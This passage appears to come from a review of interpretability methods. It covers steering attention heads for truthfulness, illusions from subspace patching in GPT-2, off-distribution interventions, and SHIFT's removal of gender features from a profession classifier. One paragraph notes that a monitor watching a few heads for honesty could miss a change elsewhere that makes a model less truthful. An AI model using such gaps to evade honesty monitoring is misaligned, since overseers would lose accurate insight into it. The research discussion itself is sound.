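The chosen heads did keep one advantage, slightly better multiple-choice scores, which measure whether the model assigns a true answer a higher probability than the false ones on a fixed list. This resembles the probing task used to select the heads, since both involve answers that someone else has written. A model can rank a true answer above a false one and still write something different from either. Wang and Veitch suggest that the chosen heads may be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it writes, but caution that their results are not rigorous evidence for this either.

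### What can be imposed and what normally happens

One objection is that an optimized edit shows what someone can make a network do from a given location, which may have little to do with what that location ordinarily does. Editing a head can change the answer whatever the head normally contributes, and the edit can even act through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. A successful edit therefore doesn't rule out that other components normally control the answer.

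This is good support for the claim that the chosen heads normally carry information about truth, but it doesn't show that they alone control truthfulness. If they did, even the best edit elsewhere in the model should leave its truthfulness unchanged. The stronger claim matters in practice because, if it is false, someone who monitored a model's honesty by watching 16 heads could miss a change at another head that made the model less truthful.

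The objection that a successful edit shows only what an edit can impose applies to the chosen heads as well as the random ones. Anyone who dismisses the random-head results for this reason can't cite the edits at the chosen heads as evidence of what those heads normally do. That leaves only the probe results, which don't show that the model uses the information they detect.

ITI's own edits also look more like imposition. Its *σ* covers true and false answers together, so their averages can naturally differ by at most about two standard deviations. The strengths that worked best moved each head by 15 or 20 standard deviations, at least seven times that limit.

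A related method shows how much the size can matter. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied function vectors, which researchers build by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on a task. They gave a Qwen model examples of turning verbs into the past tense and a Llama model examples of translation into Spanish. In one version of each prompt the examples were correct, and in the other the answers were shuffled, so the model did not carry out the task. They then tried to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompts. The table gives each result as a share of the gain from copying in the correct run's activations at the chosen layer and all later ones.

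| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the activation from the correct run | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at full size | 54.4% | 82.4% |

Natural size means the size of the difference between the correct and shuffled runs. The full vectors were 77 times that size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. They worked well without recreating the state the model reaches at that layer when it does the task normally. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model and picked settings where steering was strong, so the ratios may not be typical.

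They also describe an edit that does seem to change something the model normally uses. They fine-tuned a model to track a hidden value through a series of moves, then changed its internal record of the current value without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered value in 80 and 91 per cent of cases, against about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. When the next move was different, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one fixed answer.

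In the first version of the task, a function vector also produced the intended next value in 64 per cent of cases, but at most 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the part of the activations that the successful edit had used. Someone who looked only at the outputs could have concluded that the two edits worked by the same mechanism.

### Fairer tests of the chosen heads

Wang and Veitch's control also gave the random heads a less obvious advantage. As they describe the method, an edit changes only the chosen heads, but its strength depends on the output of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information about truth from another head in the layer that has an accurate probe. They mention that the strength could be constant, but they let it vary to get closer to the best edit. Repeating the experiment with a constant strength would show how much this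 flexibility contributes.

Ablation avoids the problem of edit quality almost entirely because it doesn't require choosing a direction. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applied it to heads selected for copying text in a model with 144 heads. On fresh examples, ablating the selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 in log-probability, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect as the selected heads. The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is weaker, because the difference between their effects on copying and on arithmetic was within the range for random heads. Ablating ITI's heads would better test their normal role than another edit would, although backup heads could hide their contribution.

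*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ran a similar test on a truth probe for a newer model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It broke the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answers were to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12 per cent. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked high only by probe weight and 1 per cent for random features. The 27 per cent is partly a result of the selection, since the second ranking had already picked out influential features. The difference between 6 and 1 per cent is more informative, and suggests that features selected for the probe alone have some influence on the model's answers, but not much.

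These papers separate claims that ITI's success had made easy to conflate. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports that adding a direction made two video-language models more ready to commit to an answer, but subtracting the corresponding activity had no specific effect. The paper therefore explicitly claims only that adding the direction affects the models, not that they need it.

### How far the result extends

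Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or rebuttal of Wang and Veitch's experiment. It covers one behaviour, one benchmark and one 7-billion-parameter model, which was released in 2023 and is far weaker than current ones. They trained on 60 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions and tested on others from the same set, so the optimized edits may have taught the model a cautious style of answering that suits the benchmark. Many heads might produce that style when edited, even if few could make the model more accurate about the world.

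Some behaviours are harder to impose. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles by trial and error. By the end of a solution, probes could predict whether the final answer would be right with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet no direction consistently improved the model's reasoning, even when they optimized it for correct answers. The model is tiny, and they added a fixed vector rather than an edit that adapts to the activations. But the result suggests that optimization can't produce every behaviour from every location. Success at random heads was therefore not guaranteed, which makes it a finding about truthfulness on this benchmark.

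Work on related questions mostly supports Wang and Veitch's caution. Hase and colleagues had already found the mismatch between tracing and fact editing. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) question whether changing the parameters linked to some knowledge indicates that a method has removed it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour does not determine a unique steering vector, even at a fixed layer, and reports supporting experiments on newer Llama and Qwen models.

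The best evidence that the choice of heads matters comes from *REAL* (2025), which chooses them differently. Its selection improved multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA both for ITI and for LoFiT, a method that trains the added vectors on preferences much as Wang and Veitch did. Better locations can apparently still help when the edits are good. But Wang and Veitch's chosen heads also kept an advantage on this kind of score, and beating another selection method doesn't show how random heads would do with the same training.

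## Patching a subspace that the network does not normally use

Optimized edits at random attention heads may work by putting the network into a state it does not normally reach. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can mislead in a similar way when researchers copy only part of an activation.

They have a good reason to copy only part of it. A feature such as the order of two names often corresponds to a direction in the activations, not to a single unit or a whole layer. Subspace patching therefore replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction:

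*patched activation = a + (v·a′ − v·a)v*

Here *a* is the activation in the current run, *a′* is the activation in the other run, and *v* is the direction, scaled to length one. The projection *v·a* measures how far the activation extends along *v*. For example, patching (2, 3) from (7, 9) along (1, 0) gives (7, 3). Problems arise when the direction combines several units.

### A toy network with a dormant unit

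Makelov and colleagues built a network that takes a number *x*, computes three hidden units with values (*x*, 0, *x*), and adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is 0·*x* + 2·0 + 1·*x* = *x*, which comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is causally disconnected, because its weight is zero. The second unit is dormant because its value is always zero, though changing that value would change the output.

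Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches from a run with input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The current activation is (1, 0, 1), and its projection on the direction is 1/√2.
2. The other activation is (5, 0, 5), and its projection is 5/√2.
3. The difference, 4/√2, multiplied by the direction gives (2, 2, 0).
4. Adding this to the current activation gives (3, 2, 1).
5. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

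For any two inputs, the patch changes each of the first two units by (*x′* − *x*)/2. The output becomes 2·(*x′* − *x*)/2 + *x* = *x′*, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit. But patching the first unit alone gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, and patching the second alone replaces a zero with a zero. Patching the combined direction works because the first unit varies with the input and the second affects the output. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network normally passes its input along this direction. The third unit does that in every normal run, and the patch leaves its value unchanged.

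### The order of two names in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. The model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already studied how it does this. Heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the running total that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

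Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal's direction using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the effect a hypothesis predicts. Here, patching from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should make the model favour the repeated name. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the running total after layer 8, then tested both on new names and sentence templates.

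A matrix converts the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of those activations cannot affect the outputs. The researchers split the trained direction into a disconnected part within those dimensions and a connected part at right angles to them. Every direction in the running total affects some later component, so there they treated a direction as disconnected if it did not affect where the three main copying heads attend.

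Their main measure uses the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the repeated name:

*reduction = 1 − (gap after patching ÷ gap before patching)*

A value above 100 per cent means that the model on average scores the repeated name higher. The last column gives interchange accuracy, the share of patches that made the repeated name the model's answer.

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in gap | Interchange accuracy |
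|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The average gap before patching was about 3.5, which means the model gave the right name about 33 times the probability of the repeated one. Reducing that gap by 46.7 per cent lowers the ratio to about 6. This effect is large, given that the MLP as a whole has no such effect, but most of it disappears without the disconnected part. In the running total, by contrast, the connected part works nearly as well as the full direction.

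Further checks pointed to a dormant pathway. The disconnected part of the MLP direction distinguished the two name orders much better than the connected part. Along the direction that the copying heads read, the MLP's output depended only weakly on name order before the patch, but strongly after it. Using 100 dimensions instead of one did not help much. The 100-dimensional patch reduced the gap by 62 per cent, but by only 17 per cent when the researchers patched the connected and disconnected parts separately.

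The most informative check was a control in which Makelov and colleagues gave a copy of the MLP random weights, trained a direction in its activations, and added the change produced by patching to the real MLP's output. This reduced the gap even more than patching the trained MLP had. The random MLP still received information about name order from the running total, so its position in the network was enough for a suitable direction to exist, whatever its weights. A working patch at this location is therefore poor evidence that the MLP learned to carry the signal.

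### The same effect in fact editing

Makelov and colleagues found a similar result for factual recall. In GPT2-XL, they trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, so that patching along it from "The Colosseum is in" would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patches often worked, but the effect disappeared when they used only the connected part of each direction or replaced the whole MLP activation.

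This helps to explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing gave little sign of them. ROME adds a new term to an MLP's output, and setting the projection along a direction to zero adds a similar one:

*ROME adds (b·h)a; the subspace edit adds −(v·h)Wv*

*h* is the MLP's hidden activation and *W* is its output matrix. The vector *b* detects the subject, and *a* pushes the model towards the new answer. For the edit to imitate ROME, the connected part of *v* has to make *Wv* point the same way as *a*. The disconnected part does not affect *Wv*, so it can help *v·h* track the subject. This version of the edit doesn't restrict *v* to length one.

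In layers 20 to 35, the imitation closely matched ROME. Without the disconnected part, every rewrite score was below 0.001. An edit can therefore combine information about the subject with a dormant route to the output, even in a layer that never stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a defect in ROME, since the purpose of an edit is to change the model. Like Hase and colleagues, they object only to treating a successful edit as evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

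### Whether such results are illusions

Makelov and colleagues call these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the cases as ordinary facts about how networks represent information.

They first tried the check for a disconnected part on the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues accept as the genuine direction. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5, patching with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would fail the check even though it alone carries the input to the output. The supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6 by the same calculation, so it looks more genuine than the third unit.

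Both numbers depend on leaving the connected part shorter than length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length one, and claim that this strengthens their objection. But the toy network has only one connected dimension, so rescaling turns both directions into (0, 2, 1)/√5, and both give an output of 5. The rescaled check therefore can't separate them either. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has hundreds of connected dimensions.

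A second argument is that the toy network has more than one correct description. We can measure its activations along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2 instead of along the first two units. These directions contribute *x* and −*x* to the output, so the network computes *x* − *x* + *x*, and the patch changes the first *x* to *x′*. In this description, the patched direction is one of two active routes that normally cancel each other.

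Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They agree that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, and admit that they can't rule out cancelling routes in GPT-2. But they consider such routes unlikely, because a random MLP also contains a direction that works, and because the same argument would apply to almost every MLP between two components that exchange a signal. It would surprise them if all those MLPs took part in the task.

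Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, and report that DAS often does much better, reaching about 85 per cent in their work on another model. They think the reduction in the gap is misleading, because if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap falls by about 50 per cent but the answer stays the same. But the gaps in GPT-2 were much larger, and Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually share a signal, so one component can matter even if it cannot change the answer alone.

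The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. The experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may only produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues would train a direction on many examples and test it on others.

The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they also found an interchange accuracy of about 4 per cent in the MLP, against 70 per cent in the running total. If two routes cancel exactly on every ordinary input, ordinary runs cannot distinguish them from a dormant pathway, but sentences on which the cancellation fails could. If the MLP's contribution varied on such sentences and the model's answer varied with it, that would support the view that the model uses these routes. If the contribution stayed constant across a wide range of text, a dormant pathway would be the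 better description. A learned route should also work better than one in a random MLP, and on this point the existing evidence favours Makelov and colleagues.

Neither experiment shows that DAS misleads researchers who use it carefully. Showing this would require a direction that is trained on many examples and changes most answers on new ones, yet depends on its disconnected part. The MLP direction for names rarely changed the answer, and the directions for facts never had to work on new facts.

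### Activations outside the normal range

The patched state (3, 2, 1) in the toy network cannot occur in a normal run, where the second unit is always zero. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study such departures from the normal range, which they call divergence, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

Divergence from normal activations is hard to avoid, even when every copied number comes from a real run. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem for every possible patch.

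Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models for three common methods: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. In each case, the changed activations differed more from normal ones than two sets of normal activations differed from each other. Larger edits can move activations further from normal. This is one reason that controls for steering experiments, including those on Claude models, should be as strong as the steering itself.

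Divergence can be harmless if it lies along a direction that has no effect on a later layer's output, or if that output depends only on whether a number is positive. In the second case, changing 2 to 5 makes no difference, even if 5 never normally occurs alongside the other values. But whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim, because a change that leaves the final answer intact may still alter intermediate steps and could mislead a researcher who wants to explain them.

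Divergence is more dangerous when it activates a pathway that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads four numbers, *h₁* to *h₄*, and has three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- Unit 1: 0.75*h₁* + 0.25*h₂* + 0.5*h₄* − 0.5
- Unit 2: *h₂* − 0.5
- Unit 3: *h₁* + *h₂* − *h₃* − *h₄*

The network outputs class A if the units add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two normal activations. The average activation for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds this difference to the activations for B.

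| Case | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

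The intervention turns both B cases into A, but this 100 per cent success rate does not show that it works differently in each case. In the first case, it works only through unit 3, which is never active in normal runs. In the second, it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for some normal A inputs.

A fix that creates an unusual activation can also pass every test in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, that depends on a separate signal from the context. After the intervention on the first B case, the network correctly outputs A when this signal is below 0.75 but outputs C when it is higher, even though no signal below 1 produces C in normal runs. They recommend reporting how far an intervention diverges from normal activations and testing it in several contexts, although nobody can test them all.

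In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, two parts of an activation normally cancel, and patching only one of them changes the answer. They count this as misleading because the patch does not show how the network normally reaches its answer. So even if Wu and colleagues are right that the MLP contains cancelling routes, a successful patch along one of them would not show that this route normally determines the answer.

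As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. If a patch should produce a state where one variable is *u* and another is *w*, they average normal activations that have both values and penalise the patched activation for differing from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy.

They tested a second version, which applies the penalty only to the directions that DAS identifies as causal, on a small classifier with artificial data. A measure of divergence fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007 with this version, while interchange accuracy was above 99 per cent for both. Directions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. Across runs, accuracy on those classes was higher when divergence was lower, and divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the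 variation in accuracy. This suggests that keeping activations near their normal range makes an interpretation more general, at least in a simple setting. But the penalty does not distinguish harmless from harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues stress that it makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

### Finding the inputs on which an interpretation holds

An interchange accuracy between chance and 100 per cent is hard to interpret, because a hypothesis might be roughly right everywhere or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a way to distinguish these possibilities:

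1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a location or direction that seems to represent a variable in the hypothesis.
3. Patch between pairs of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both results match the hypothesis. Then look for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether new inputs belong to the group.

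They demonstrate the method on GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned to compute "(*p* and *q*) or *r*", where each of the three statements is true half the time. DAS found an early location that seemed to represent the final answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 78 per cent. The inputs fell into two groups. In one, "*p* and *q*" was false, so the answer depended only on *r*. In the other, it was true, so the answer was true whatever *r* was. Patching worked within each group but often failed between them.

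A wrong hypothesis could score so well if the location represents only *r* and the network adds "*p* and *q*" later. A patch would then contradict the hypothesis only if *r* is false in the source input and the two inputs differ on "*p* and *q*". For random pairs, the probability of this is 1/2 × 3/8, or about 19 per cent. The false claim that the location represents the final answer would therefore pass about 81 per cent of the tests, close to the accuracy obtained with DAS.

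Li and colleagues used the division to add "*p* and *q*" to the hypothesis as a separate variable, and they recovered the full structure of the task by repeating the procedure. The groups would also indicate where a fix based on the interpretation should work and where it should fail. This prediction needs testing on new inputs, because the high accuracy within a group is partly a result of how the method selects the group. The method also links inputs by patching, and a patch that works through a dormant pathway could link them too.

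## Removing gender features from a profession classifier

On VQA-CP, a fix could raise accuracy just by making a model forget the common answers. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested a fix on data that break a spurious correlation but on which this kind of forgetting would not raise accuracy.

The classifiers were trained to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier could therefore get every training example right by recognising either the profession or words such as "she" and "his", and nobody could tell from the training data which it was doing. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

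Each classifier was linear and took the activations of a language model as input, either Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) or the larger Gemma-2-2B. The diagnosis was that the classifiers relied on gender, through features that a person could recognise as irrelevant to the profession.

### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT. It has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to express the language model's activations as features, and keep the features that most affect the classifier's output.
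2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original training set, using activations from the edited model.

Ablating every feature separately in the first step would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effects:

*estimated effect of a feature = activation × rate at which the output changes with that activation*

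If a feature has an activation of 4 and each extra unit adds 0.5 to the score for "nurse", setting the feature to zero should lower the score by about 2. The rate can change as the activation falls, so the estimate uses the average rate over ten points between 4 and zero.

This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. In the second step, the researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made the language model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They used no extra labelled biographies.

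### Accuracy on balanced data

The table gives three measures on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 per cent on this measure. The worst group is whichever of the four groups has the lowest profession accuracy.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst group |
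|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| Best neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Best features ablated | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
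| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only inputs are measures of how closely a biography's representation matches each concept on a list. To choose the "best" neurons and features, the researchers used the balanced data to find those that most influenced gender accuracy, then ablated the same number that SHIFT had ablated. SHIFT had no access to the balanced data.

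With retraining, SHIFT matched the profession accuracy of classifiers trained on balanced data. Retraining mattered most for Gemma, where ablation alone left accuracy for one group at 50 per cent. Ablating neurons worked less well, even with help from the balanced data, because the neurons that carried gender information also helped the classifier recognise professions.

### Why the balanced test is informative

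Because the four groups are equally large, the two accuracies also show how the classifier did on each half of the test set. One half has the same pairing of gender and profession as the training data, and the other has the opposite pairing:

*accuracy on the familiar pairing = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 50*

*accuracy on the opposite pairing = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50*

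For Pythia, the original classifier correctly classified 99.3 per cent of male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5 per cent of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT without retraining changed these figures to 92.5 and 84.5 per cent. On a test set with only male professors and female nurses, the original classifier would therefore have looked almost perfect, and the fix would have looked like a loss of about 7 percentage points.

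The balanced test also rules out the explanation that undermined HINT and SCR. A classifier that always answers "nurse" or guesses at random scores 50 per cent on both halves. Weakening a preference for one answer, or damaging the classifier in general, therefore cannot raise accuracy on the opposite pairing to 84.5 per cent, and the classifier has to use information about the profession to score that high.

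The test supports the diagnosis even before the fix, because the classifier's accuracy on the opposite pairing is 24.5 per cent, far below chance, as expected if it mostly follows gender. The fix adds evidence that the ablated features carried much of the gender information the classifier relied on. The grading was also more independent than in the hard debiasing of word embeddings.

Retraining provides a further check because the classifier can still use gender to predict the training labels. If gender had remained the easier cue after ablation, gender accuracy would probably have risen again, but it stayed close to 50 per cent in both models. This does not show that the gender information was gone, because profession also predicts every training label and the classifier could have relied on that instead. Training a new probe to predict gender from the edited activations, as Gonen and Goldberg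 did with word embeddings, would test directly whether the information remained.

### Whether other features would have done as well

Marks and colleagues first published the experiment in 2024, with Pythia alone and without the random control. The control's near-zero effect answered the simplest objection by showing that ablating arbitrary features isn't enough. But the control is weak because each feature is active on few inputs, so most randomly chosen features probably did nothing in these biographies. The result is therefore little evidence about whether the human judgements mattered.

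Those judgements spared few features from ablation, only 12 of the 67 in Pythia and 3 of the 46 in Gemma. Ablating 55 of the 67 Pythia features at random would, on average, remove about 45 of the features the researchers removed. Marks and colleagues found that ablating the "best" features gave comparable accuracy, and they take this as a sign that people chose optimally or nearly so. But both selections came from the same short list, so they must share at least 43 of 55 features in Pythia and 40 of 43 in Gemma. Ablating the whole short list, or random selections from it, would show how much the judgements added.

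*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too easy. It divides the 55 Pythia features into 10 from the embedding, where the model has only looked up each token, and 45 from later stages. It also describes a fix that needs no autoencoder, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training.

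| Change to the Pythia classifier | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablate the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate the 45 later features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, train on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Deleting words did about as well as SHIFT with retraining, although accuracy was only 86.5 per cent when the classifier read layer 4, as in the original experiment. This strengthens the diagnosis that gender misled the classifier, because deleting words doesn't rely on any interpretation of the features. But it weakens the case that SHIFT needed a detailed understanding of the model, because an autoencoder that had found only features for individual words could have passed the same test.

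The success of two separate sets of features casts less doubt on their interpretation than the success of random attention heads cast on Wang and Veitch's chosen heads. Both sets came from features already identified as gender-related, and the later features probably depend on those in the embedding, so ablation can interrupt the same signal at either stage.

The post notes promising results on more complex datasets, including from work that ablates concepts during fine-tuning, and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. But it considers those settings fairly artificial too. A harder test would require separating concepts that no list of words can distinguish, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it merely pleases the user.

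A good fix should also preserve legitimate uses of gender information, but the biography task doesn't measure whether it does. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tested this in Gemma-2-9B. Ablating selected features reduced stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise the demographic associations of names. The best way to select features differed between types of bias, so a method that works for gender and professions may not work for another spurious correlation.

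### When nobody knows the unwanted cue

Deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem. SHIFT could be more useful when nobody knows what the problem is, because a person only has to recognise that a feature is irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues present this as one of its main advantages, but their experiment is weak evidence for it because they had chosen gender as the unwanted cue. In a blind version, the person inspecting the features would not know which correlation the training set contained.

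Relevance may be harder to judge for other cues. A feature that responds to childbirth might help identify a nurse who works on a maternity ward, but it might also reveal that the writer is a mother. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and tasks. Two careful people could therefore ablate different features and produce classifiers that fail on different biographies.

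The balanced test has the same limitation as deleting words, because building it requires labels for the unwanted cue. If the nurses' biographies were also shorter than the professors', balancing gender would leave that correlation in place. A high score would then show only that the classifier no longer depended on gender.

### From a repair method to a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into one of eight measures for comparing sparse autoencoders. Their version, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), replaces the human judge with a second probe. This probe learns to predict the unwanted label, such as gender, and the benchmark ablates the features that contribute most to its output. It then tests the original classifier on balanced data. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the formula:

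*score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy when trained on balanced data − original accuracy)*

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that a score of 0 means ablation recovered none of the lost accuracy, and a score of 1 means it recovered all of it. Applied to the original SHIFT results without retraining, the formula gives 26.6 ÷ 31.1, or 0.86, for Pythia and 8.3 ÷ 27.3, or 0.30, for Gemma. With retraining, both scores are about 1. Retraining can therefore affect the score more than the choice of features does. The standard benchmark does not retrain the classifier, but *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* describes training it after the ablation, so published scores may not be comparable.

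An earlier version of the benchmark, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), used a language model to judge whether the selected features were interpretable. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, so leaving it out makes a modest difference to how autoencoders compare. But the benchmark measures only part of what SHIFT was meant to do. A good score shows that a few features carry a known cue and that removing them leaves the intended information usable, but not that a person could have discovered the cue.

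Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders. For most types, larger dictionaries scored worse on SCR, even when the researchers varied the number of ablated features. They suggest that a larger dictionary may split one concept into many narrow features, so removing a few leaves much of the concept behind. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail, generally improved with size in Gemma-2-2B but had no such advantage in Pythia-160M. Autoencoders that reconstructed activations more accurately did not reliably score better.

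The range of tasks is also narrow. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the standard SCR setup uses two datasets and ablates ten features. Karvonen and colleagues note that such measures can cover only concepts with reliable labels, which are a small fraction of what a language model represents.

### Whether the same features appear again

A diagnosis in terms of features depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. Training a sparse autoencoder again on the same network with a different random seed can produce different features, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's known failure modes.

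This is a bigger problem for the label of a single feature than for the repair as a whole. Suppose one autoencoder has a feature for all female pronouns, and another has separate features for "she" and "her". Ablating the first autoencoder's one feature could have the same effect on the classifier as ablating the second's two, even though the features differ. To test this, researchers could repeat SHIFT with several autoencoders trained from different seeds and check whether the repaired classifiers make the same mistakes. SHIFT worked with both Pythia and Gemma, so the method does not depend on one dictionary, but this does not show that a particular feature would reappear in another.

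The features researchers find also depend on the data they use. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat-formatted text, but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also warn that an autoencoder trained on data in which gender and profession are correlated could learn a feature that combines them. Someone applying SHIFT would then have to either ablate the feature and lose information about the profession, or keep it and preserve the bias.

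Even a stable feature can have gaps. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature that seems to represent words starting with "S" but activates on only 95 per cent of them, because more specific features have absorbed the rest. If a feature for female pronouns had similar gaps, ablating it would leave some gender information in place, and a researcher who looked only at the examples that activate it most would not see the gaps.

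Autoencoders also miss some of the network's activity. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used two autoencoders, one general and one specialised, to map the features behind a Pythia-70M biography classifier. Both maps included influential error terms, which are parts of the activations that the autoencoder does not express as features. A person using SHIFT can't inspect or remove these error terms.

### How practitioners test an interpretation

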